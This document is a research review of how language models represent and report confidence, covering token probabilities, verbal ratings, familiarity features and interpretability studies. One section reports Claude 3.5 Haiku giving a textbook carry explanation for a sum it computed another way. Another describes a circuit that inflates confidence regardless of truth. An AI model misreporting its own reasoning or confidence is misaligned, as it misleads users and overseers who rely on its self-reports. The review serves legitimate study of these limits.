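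GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to choose one of four options. Its token probability, adjusted on a separate set of questions, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Kumaran and colleagues then added a fifth option, declining to answer, and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and tended to decline those on which its token probability had been low in the first round. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. Token probability predicted declining far better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

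GPT-4o's decisions about which questions to decline were only weakly related to whether it would have answered them correctly. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%, and it gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones than in the first round. If it had declined the questions on which its token probability was lowest, an AUROC of 0.90 would imply that about 94% of the remaining answers were right, assuming normally distributed evidence. Some of the shortfall arises because GPT-4o's preferred option changed between rounds on about 18% of the questions. Most of it seems to arise because GPT-4o has better information about its answers than it uses when deciding whether to give them.

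In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did. But stated confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. So models appear to act partly on a self-assessment that predicts accuracy less well than their token probabilities do.

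To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Using questions the model had answered correctly, they subtracted its average activations when it was less confident from its average activations when it was more confident. The model declined to answer 28.2% of new questions without any change, 7.0% when they added this difference to its activations, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

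The experiment shows that something inside the model controls whether it declines to answer, but it is less clear that this is confidence in being right. Confidence was measured as how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so a pattern built from that gap could encode a readiness to decline instead. The statistical analysis attributes about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence, but it also counts the probability of declining as part of confidence, so it can't rule this out.

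In a last experiment, they told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o followed the instruction in its own way. Leaving out a small correction for difficulty, the threshold $T^{*}$ at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was

$$T^{*} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

where $c$ is its token-probability confidence in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T^{*} = c$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already declined half of the time when the threshold was 46%, and at 60% confidence a threshold of about 10% was enough. The wording also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, but 13 of 20 paraphrases of it made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%. A person can't therefore tell how confident a model is from the bare fact that it answered.

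Other tests that avoid self-description also reach qualified conclusions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) finds that models have some ability to act on what they know, but that it is coarse, appears only in some contexts, and seems different in kind from the human ability. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, models were allowed to delegate questions they expected to get wrong. Several models failed this test when they had to produce a fact themselves but passed it when the right answer was among the options given. Part of the failure may come from delegating too often, which would hide whatever self-knowledge they had. If it doesn't, confidence is less reliable when a model has to produce an answer without options, and multiple-choice results overstate its reliability.

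### What an explanation does to confidence

Even a poor explanation can affect how much people trust an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge by the explanations. Their ratings had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence, which participants could not see.

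In a further experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. The models had chosen their answers before writing the explanations, so the extra length could not have improved them. It didn't help people spot wrong answers either. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A".

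Such phrases can be useful if they match the model's confidence. When Steyvers and his co-workers kept only the ratings that people had given in those cases, the ratings were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. A few words based on token probability thus helped readers judge the answers more than a paragraph of reasons did.

Models may respond to explanations in a similar way. Lukassen and colleagues also had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge the electricity forecasts. The models received the data with either no explanation, an explanation of that forecast, or an explanation written about a different week.

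| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The right explanation raised confidence (p = 0.002), and the irrelevant one seems to have done so too, though it just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text affects confidence regardless of its content. That is plausible, but the effect is small, and failing to find a difference between the two explanations doesn't prove they work equally well. In a similar experiment they ran, adding an explanation to the full data did not raise confidence significantly.

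When the data behind the forecasts was corrupted, making the forecasts unreliable, the judges noticed 30% of the time without an explanation and only 15% with one. The explanations described the corrupted figures as if nothing were wrong with them. The judges' confidence stayed high throughout, and the answers they were more confident in were less often right (an AUROC below 0.5).

In these experiments, the models judged someone else's forecast. If a model's own explanation affects it the same way, asking the model to state a rule before it rates its confidence could raise the rating whether or not the rule is right. Experimenters comparing stated and unstated rules should therefore collect the confidence ratings first.

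### Training models to state their confidence

Models often have better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys, so Steyvers, Belem and Smyth tried to train GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to report it. They sampled ten answers to each training question and counted how many matched the most common one. They then worked out how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state roughly that figure. For example, if eight of the ten samples agree and such answers are right 60% of the time, the model is trained to state about 0.60.

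The table shows GPT-4.1 mini before and after training on a mixture of the first three sets of questions. The model was not trained on the other three.

| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
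| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so easier questions don't explain the higher AUROCs. The gains are large on familiar kinds of question and modest on new ones. On TruthfulQA, sensitivity improved while calibration got worse, which is a good reason to report both.

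When the researchers trained the model to state the raw level of agreement among its answers, without converting it into a share of correct answers, the AUROC was about the same but the ECE was much higher, for example 0.31 instead of 0.04 on MMLU-Pro. The model learns to separate right from wrong by learning how consistent its answers are, and it needs the correct answers in training only to match its stated confidence to its accuracy.

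The skill did not carry over to another way of expressing confidence. Training models to give a number did not help them choose which of two questions they would answer correctly, nor did training them to choose improve their numbers. Training on both tasks together improved the numbers, raising GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC on the medical questions to 0.79. It also improved that model's choices, at least when scored by how consistent its answers were, but made Llama's choices worse.

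*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes that models already have a weak ability to evaluate their answers, and that training connects this ability to what they report. The sharp improvement on school mathematics fits that idea, since GPT-4.1 mini could already pick out the problems it would solve. The lack of transfer between numbers and choices fits it less well, because if both relied on the same ability, training on one should have improved the other.

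None of the six sets of questions required a model to learn a hidden rule, and this kind of training has a weakness on questions that do. A model that has learned the wrong rule and applies it every time will give the same answer all ten times. It will then report high confidence, unless such consistent mistakes were common enough in its training questions to lower the confidence it learned to report when all ten answers agree.

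## Familiarity as a source of model confidence

In the grammar experiments, people who couldn't state a rule judged each string by how familiar it felt, and their confidence rose with that feeling. A language model could do something similar. Some names appear thousands of times in its training data, and others appear once or never. If exposure raises the model's confidence, that confidence will be useful when the familiar answer is usually right and misleading when it isn't. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions about people, places and works, because researchers can estimate how famous those are. None of these experiments required the model to explain a rule.

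### Fame and knowledge

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* examines whether a model's self-rated confidence follows the fame of a question's subject or the model's knowledge of the fact. The experiment used 200 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects that vary widely in popularity. Half were about subjects with many Wikipedia page views and half were about subjects with very few. The experiment tested six models, two of them both with and without a thinking mode, for a total of eight configurations. Each model saw a document containing a false answer, reasoned in writing, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered. For most models, earlier tests showed whether they could answer the same questions without the document.

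Across all questions, confidence rose with page views (a rank correlation of 0.31) because models gave ratings of about 5 for the famous half of the subjects and 3 for the obscure half. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to page views (a correlation of −0.005) but slightly higher when models had known the fact beforehand (a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variation in confidence). If models had known half of the obscure facts, the second correlation would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.58.

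The models differed in how closely their ratings followed each of the two:

| Model (thinking mode off) | Correlation with fame | Correlation with having known the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.13 |

These figures combine famous and obscure subjects, which makes the last column look better than it should. A model whose confidence depended only on a subject's fame would still be more confident about facts it had learned, because models learn more facts about famous subjects. The result for obscure subjects alone is better evidence that confidence tracks what the model has learned. Even for those subjects, the false document may have affected the ratings. In one version of the task, the model had to answer from the document alone, so its rating expressed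 confidence in the document. The scale was also coarse, and 91% of Gemini's ratings were 5.

### Popular wrong answers

Both the subject of a question and its answer can be familiar to a model. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of each name by how many Wikipedia pages in different languages link to it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer, such as a film and a director. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

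The table shows the median popularity of the names in GPT-3.5's answers.

| | Directors | Performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28 | 64 | 132 |
| Wrong answers the model gave | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Correct answers the model missed | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones, or more closely associated with the question. The medians support the popularity claim strongly for birthplaces and weakly for performers, but the typical wrong director was much less famous than the right one. For players' birthplaces, GPT-3.5 seems to have defaulted to a few big cities when it lacked the answer. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct names, compared with about 80% of its wrong directors and performers.

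The models' confidence depended more on how often the subject of the question and the answer appeared together than on how famous the answer was. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong performer of a song, it was more confident if that performer and the song appeared together in more articles, with a correlation of 0.66 after controlling for the popularity of each. The correlation was 0.50 for wrong directors and only 0.04 for wrong birthplaces. For the other five models, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 on films and songs, and it did not weaken in the larger Qwen2.5 models. This could happen if, for example, a model names a film's producer as its director because the producer and the film often appear together.

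On most of these questions, though, the familiarity of a pairing is a good guide to whether the answer is right. For GPT-3.5, a right answer typically appeared with its film in 9 articles, and a wrong answer in 2. A cut-off on this count alone sorted right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did for films (88% vs. 82%) and songs (87% vs. 81%), but worse for birthplaces (62% vs. 69%).

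Ni and colleagues then trained a small network to combine the count with token probability, and the average AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.88. The same network given only token probability stayed at 0.84. Token probability therefore leaves out some useful information about how familiar a pairing is. But the small network, like a probe, learned from answers already marked right or wrong. The Wikipedia counts are also only a substitute for counts from the models' training data. The experiment doesn't show that popularity causes the confidence.

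### When the familiar answer is wrong

In an invented example, a model names capital cities, and its confidence in each answer is a score from 0 to 100 for how familiar the city's name is. It answers six ordinary questions and six about countries whose best-known city isn't the capital.

| Ordinary questions | Confidence | Best-known city isn't the capital | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Paris (right) | 98 | Canada: Ottawa (right) | 70 |
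| Japan: Tokyo (right) | 96 | Brazil: Brasília (right) | 60 |
| Egypt: Cairo (right) | 90 | Turkey: Ankara (right) | 58 |
| Bhutan: Thimphu (right) | 35 | Kazakhstan: Astana (right) | 45 |
| Chad: Khartoum (wrong) | 55 | Australia: Sydney (wrong) | 97 |
| Kyrgyzstan: Osh (wrong) | 30 | Nigeria: Lagos (wrong) | 65 |

Each set has four right answers and two wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. On the ordinary questions, the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except Thimphu against Khartoum, so the AUROC is 0.88. On the other questions, the right answer has the higher confidence only in Ottawa against Lagos, so the AUROC is 0.13. The model is right equally often in both sets and gets its confidence in the same way, so only the relation between familiarity and truth has changed.

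With all twelve questions pooled, 19 of the 32 pairs are correctly ordered (0.59). A test made up mostly of ordinary questions would therefore hide the problem. Someone who checked the least confident answers first would start with Osh and Thimphu and reach Sydney second to last.

When GPT-3.5 named people's birthplaces, its wrong answers were typically more famous cities than its right ones, so confidence based only on a city's fame would probably have had an AUROC below 0.5. But GPT-3.5 was slightly less confident when it named a more famous city (correlation −0.18), so its token probability must reflect more than the city's fame.

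A model can also give a familiar wrong answer when it has the knowledge to avoid it. Hu's *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes two routes to an answer: a shortcut learned in training and a route that uses the details of the question. The model can take the shortcut if it was much more frequent in training. Hu's test set, TrapQA, includes questions about scientists who are easy to confuse, with extra questions that check what the model knows about them. It also includes everyday problems in which an obvious action conflicts with a condition in the question.

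Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reliably expose such mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three matched the original answer on four of the nine questions one model got wrong, and on two of the eight the other got wrong. Agreement among samples predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79.

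Verbal confidence did much better, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. If the first model had stated the same confidence in its four repeated errors as in its right answers, its AUROC could not have been above about 0.78, so its stated confidence must have been lower for at least some of those errors. The exact AUROCs are uncertain because there were so few errors, but this is a counterexample to the idea that a model always states high confidence in its repeated mistakes.

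### Learning how confidence sounds

A model may also pick up confident wording from its training data without learning when that wording is justified. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) looked for the origin of stated confidence in OLMo and Llama models with public training data. For each of 4,817 questions, a model gave an answer and a probability that it was correct. The researchers then retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply.

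They estimated a document's influence by asking whether training on it would push the model in the same direction as training on the model's own output. If $g_d$ is the gradient for the document, meaning the direction of the change, and $g_o$ is the gradient for the full exchange including the stated confidence, the influence is

$$\text{influence}(d) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_o}{\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_o\rVert}$$

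Xia and colleagues then compared the influence of every document about the content with that of every document about confidence, and divided the number of wins for content by the number of wins for confidence. A ratio below 1 means the documents about confidence had more influence. The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for OLMo-7B. They suggest that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty instead of basing them on relevant content.

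The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. When the researchers recalculated the ratio without the stated confidence, it hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio depends mainly on the question, the answer and the request, so it does little to explain why a model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.6. The document search also relied on shared words, so it could miss relevant documents that used different ones.

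More direct evidence shows that wording affects stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in different words with the same meaning, confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a cut-off of 0.8, this changed 4% to 9% of the decisions about whether to accept an answer.

### Features that mark a name as known

Wikipedia counts can only suggest what is familiar to a model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a familiarity signal inside the network itself. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into a sum of a few features from a long list. If $x$ is the list of activations, $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how active that feature is,

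$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant and most of the $a_j$ are zero. Researchers can work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that makes it active.

In one experiment, two Gemma 2 models completed facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Names in between were left out. Each feature inside the model was scored by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

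Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the activations of the post-trained Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even questions about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to give false details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

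The features came from the base model, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to an existing familiarity signal. The unknown-name feature also reduced how much later parts of the network attended to the name when retrieving facts about it. But the added features were about twice the size of the model's normal activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The signal for recognizing a name differed from the signal for answering correctly about it. In an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature whose activity before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responded to statements that something was undisclosed or under investigation. The researchers had excluded refusals, so the feature carried information about errors the model made when it did answer.

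### How a familiar name can lead to an invented fact

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, familiarity with a name can lead the model to answer. Features that make it decline to answer are active by default when someone asks it a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, and features for known names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him, but it answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan.

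To test this explanation, researchers strengthened the known-name features on the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened similar features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. The model also declined when asked about a less well-known researcher. So a name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model doesn't have the requested fact. The model then makes a guess that fits the information it has about the person, which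 is why the guess sounds plausible.

This explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and only large changes succeeded. The evidence also comes from only a few prompts and concerns whether the model answers, not how confident it would say it is.

A later study tested the difference between recognising a name and knowing facts about it in more detail. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about famous people and places, obscure real ones and invented ones. Bielik is the name of the model family. For each question, he measured how concentrated the network's activity was just before it answered. If $p_i$ is unit $i$'s share of the total squared activity in a layer, one of the measures is

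$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The value is 1 if a single unit accounts for all the activity and $1/n$ if $n$ units share it equally. This and a related measure separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size, using the better measure and the best layer each time. Choosing the best inflates the result, but with shuffled labels the AUROC reached only about 0.70 to 0.72. Famous athletes were equally easy to separate from obscure real ones, so the signal wasn't just a response to odd invented names.

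Under the more lenient of two marking schemes, the smallest model gave correct answers in all five attempts for 6 of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 33. For famous athletes alone, separating right answers from wrong ones was much harder. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, but the "wrong" group had only nine athletes. On the most evenly split test, in the smallest model, a probe reached only 0.58, lower than its result on shuffled labels.

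The models almost never acted on the familiarity signal. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once. An internal signal can therefore identify unfamiliar names almost perfectly and still have no visible effect on a model's answers.

### Comparison with human familiarity

In Scott and Dienes's calibrated familiarity model, a person compares a feeling of familiarity with an average, feels confident when the difference passes a threshold, and learns over time how much a difference means. Of these parts, the familiarity signal has the best support from language model evidence. Gemma 2 and the Bielik models clearly have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing such signals affects whether Gemma answers. But these experiments mostly compared famous names with obscure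 or invented ones. In the experiments with people, the letter strings were all new, and feelings of familiarity varied with how closely the strings resembled the training strings. It is unknown whether a language model that has learned to label such strings from examples has a comparable signal.

The threshold has partial support in language models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, known-name features have to be strong enough to overcome a default refusal, which works much like a threshold. The Bielik models recognise unfamiliar names but almost never refuse, so recognition isn't enough to give a model a working threshold. The human threshold also determines whether a person feels confident, while Claude's determines whether it answers. The model experiments don't show that models compare a name's familiarity with the average familiarity of recent items.

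The evidence that models are more confident about familiar things is mixed. Page views didn't predict confidence among the obscure PopQA subjects, which counts against fame as the relevant signal, although page views may vary too little among such subjects to test it well. The familiarity of a pairing predicts confidence better, since models were more confident in wrong directors and performers that often appeared alongside the film or song. In people, though, confidence also rises when a string feels very unfamiliar, because that is a good reason to call it invalid. These experiments didn't test whether the same is true of models, but researchers could do so by asking whether named athletes exist and checking whether the most unfamiliar names produce the most confident "no".

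There is no evidence that a model learns during a test how reliable its familiarity signal is. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, so it would have to learn from earlier items in the prompt. The nearest equivalent is post-training, in which developers can teach a model to decline questions about unfamiliar things, but this happens before the test and uses examples chosen by others. Ni and colleagues got an improvement by adding Wikipedia counts, which suggests that models' token probabilities still don't make full use of familiarity. In the invented example, a model that learned that the best-known city was usually the wrong answer could become less confident in Sydney, but a model relying on a fixed familiarity signal would keep making the same mistake.

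Even where the human and model cases otherwise match, a model's familiarity signal may not involve a feeling of familiarity. People in the grammar experiments often reported relying on that feeling. The model signals come from activations or word counts, and these experiments don't require the model to detect them. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased this tendency only slightly.

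Exposure is also much harder to establish in models. In a grammar experiment, the researchers choose every training string and know how often each person saw it. For most commercial models, outsiders have to guess at exposure from Wikipedia. Public training data helps, but even with OLMo, Xia and colleagues could examine only the documents their search retrieved.

Post-training can change how a model reports confidence without changing what is familiar to it. Xia and colleagues found that the same kinds of post-training made question-related documents more influential in some models but not in others. Two models could therefore report different confidence in their answers about a name that is equally familiar to both.

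## What the network computes when it reports confidence

The same network produces a model's answer, explanation and confidence rating. Since 2025, researchers have looked inside these networks to learn whether an explanation matches the computation behind an answer, and where a confidence rating comes from. They have not yet done both for the same answers, so any connection between the two is an inference.

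### A sum that the model misdescribes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network works along two paths at once and never carries a one. One path uses rough versions of both numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

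When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the network used a different one. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do them without that guidance. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave a standard reason for their choice instead of the real one.

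The model's explanation would still pass a behavioural test of articulation, because carrying the one gives the right answer to every sum and so matches all the model's correct answers. Even a wrong answer might not reveal that the model used a different method. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a network whose rough estimate came out at 88 instead of 92. This failure differs from that of the fine-tuned GPT-3, which couldn't state any rule that fitted its labels. Claude states a method that predicts its answers but doesn't describe how it computes them, and only an internal study could show this.

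Independent research on other models also found addition without carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right and the other two about 80%. All three models represent a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its position on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The angle of the number $a$ on a dial with period $T$ is

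$$\theta_T(a) = \frac{360^\circ \times a}{T}$$

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59, the dials read as follows:

| Dial | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The answer is about 95 |

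Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest dial, so a small error in the angle could turn 95 into 94. They are 36° apart on the dial for last digits and 180° apart on the smallest dial. The smaller dials can therefore supply the precision that the largest one lacks, much as the last-digit path does in Claude.

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that the models use these dials. In a sum such as 20 + 59, they replaced the activations for 20 with those their formula predicts for 36, then measured how much this raised the model's score for the new answer, 95. The average increase in GPT-J was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations for the new number. The formula therefore captures most of what the network uses for addition, although it worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. They also mention Nikankin and colleagues' rival account,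 that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.

Neither study was about confidence, but if a model can get a sum right and then describe a method it didn't use, its explanation is poor evidence of where its confidence comes from.

### When the confidence signal appears

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) tests two explanations of how a model produces a confidence rating. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer. Or it might assess the answer automatically, store the result, and retrieve it when it needs to give a rating.

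The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model first answered each question. A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon, and the model had to give its rating without reasoning first.

In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If those activations already encode confidence, the model must have computed it without being asked.

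In the first experiment, the researchers used only correct answers and compared the 25 in which the model was most confident with the 25 in which it was least confident. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for high confidence, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations for 200 other questions. At the line break, adding it raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, where the model produces its rating, the strongest effects came later, in layers 30 to 35. The same change had no effect at the token just after the line break.

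The second experiment tested whether the activations at the line break were enough to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the tokens of each answer with meaningless averages, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest category. They then put back the original activations at a single position in a single layer, leaving everything else disrupted. This restored 24% of the lost confidence at the line break in layer 25, but none at the next token.

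The line-break activations carry something about confidence that transfers from one question to another, and don't just store a particular answer for the model to judge later. The evidence comes from swapping these activations between questions. When a question with a high confidence rating received the activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised low ratings. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused much less change.

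Finally, they blocked attention, the part of each layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, to trace how the signal reaches the rating. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the final position's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this had its effect in earlier layers. The signal thus seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

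With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the rating had no effect. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between them, and the signal could pass through those instead. When the researchers blocked all later tokens from drawing on the line break, 20% of the ratings changed. The partial effects suggest that the route through the line break is one of several, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. Finding no effect is also weaker evidence than finding one, because blocking attention in some layers doesn't remove information that has already moved in earlier ones.

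The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, with a scale from 0 to 100, and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It held partly in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, where swapping activations at the line break still changed the ratings but erasing them did not. Information about confidence had built up over the course of its written reasoning, so the model could probably still get it from there after the erasure.

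### What the signal contains

A model's stated confidence appears to reflect more than the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including the average and the lowest, and found that together the summaries explained 10% of the variation in the model's confidence ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

They also changed the activations at the last token before the answer, which directly produce the answer's first word. This had no effect on the ratings, so the network doesn't seem to take its confidence from the point where it chooses how to begin its answer. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question, using a separate computation from the one that produces the answer.

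That evaluation did not make the ratings better than token probability at predicting which answers were correct. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12, while the average log-probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.75. The 38% is a share of the variation in the model's stated confidence, and some of that variation may be unrelated to accuracy. For example, the model might give higher ratings to some subjects or kinds of answer without being more accurate on them. Its ratings also depended on the prompt. Ratings made with the instructions before the question had a correlation of 0.63 with ratings of the same answers made with the instructions after the answer.

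Still, these results suggest how confidence could track accuracy when a model's explanation is wrong. This inference combines separate studies, because nobody has run these experiments on answers whose method the model misdescribed. Suppose a network answers 95 for 36 + 59. It could judge that answer by checking whether the size and last digit are plausible for the sum, and the same check could flag 85 or 905. The check doesn't require a record of how the network reached the answer, so the model could judge its answers fairly well while giving a false account of its method.

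The experiment's design supports this reading. When Gemma rated its confidence, it had the text of its earlier answer but none of the activations from when it first answered. It could repeat some of the original computation while rereading the question, but the lack of any effect just before the answer suggests that its rating relied little on doing so.

The inference is weaker for hidden rules. The experiments used trivia, mathematics and general knowledge, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A model might fail to recall a name but recognise that a proposed name is wrong. For the invented letter strings, the answer is only "valid" or "invalid". To check whether "valid" fits MVXVV, the network has to use the same knowledge of valid strings it used to choose the label, so if it has learned the wrong rule, the wrong label will seem to fit.

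Even then, the evaluation could separate clear cases from borderline ones, as familiarity does for people. Researchers could test this by repeating the swaps on labels for letter strings. They would first find rules that a model applies fairly well but can't state, then check whether activations after the label predict the model's errors and whether changing those activations changes its confidence ratings.

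### Components that raise confidence

A useful internal evaluation can still lead to a poor confidence rating if later parts of the network distort it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such a distortion in two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt with the true answer in its place. They measured how strongly the network favoured high numbers over low ones in each prompt. They selected cases where the true answer sharply *lowered* the model's confidence, and searched for the connections responsible for the difference.

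In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated about three quarters of the network's bias towards high numbers. Llama gave similar results. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and many were the same for all three sets of questions. This suggests that the network has a general mechanism for pushing ratings up, separate from the parts that recall particular facts.

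Zhao and colleagues next tested whether the circuit responds to whether an answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect". The table shows what they replaced "architect" with, and the average change in the preference for high ratings across questions of this kind.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 |
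| True answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit makes the model express confidence in whatever it has answered, largely regardless of whether the answer is true.

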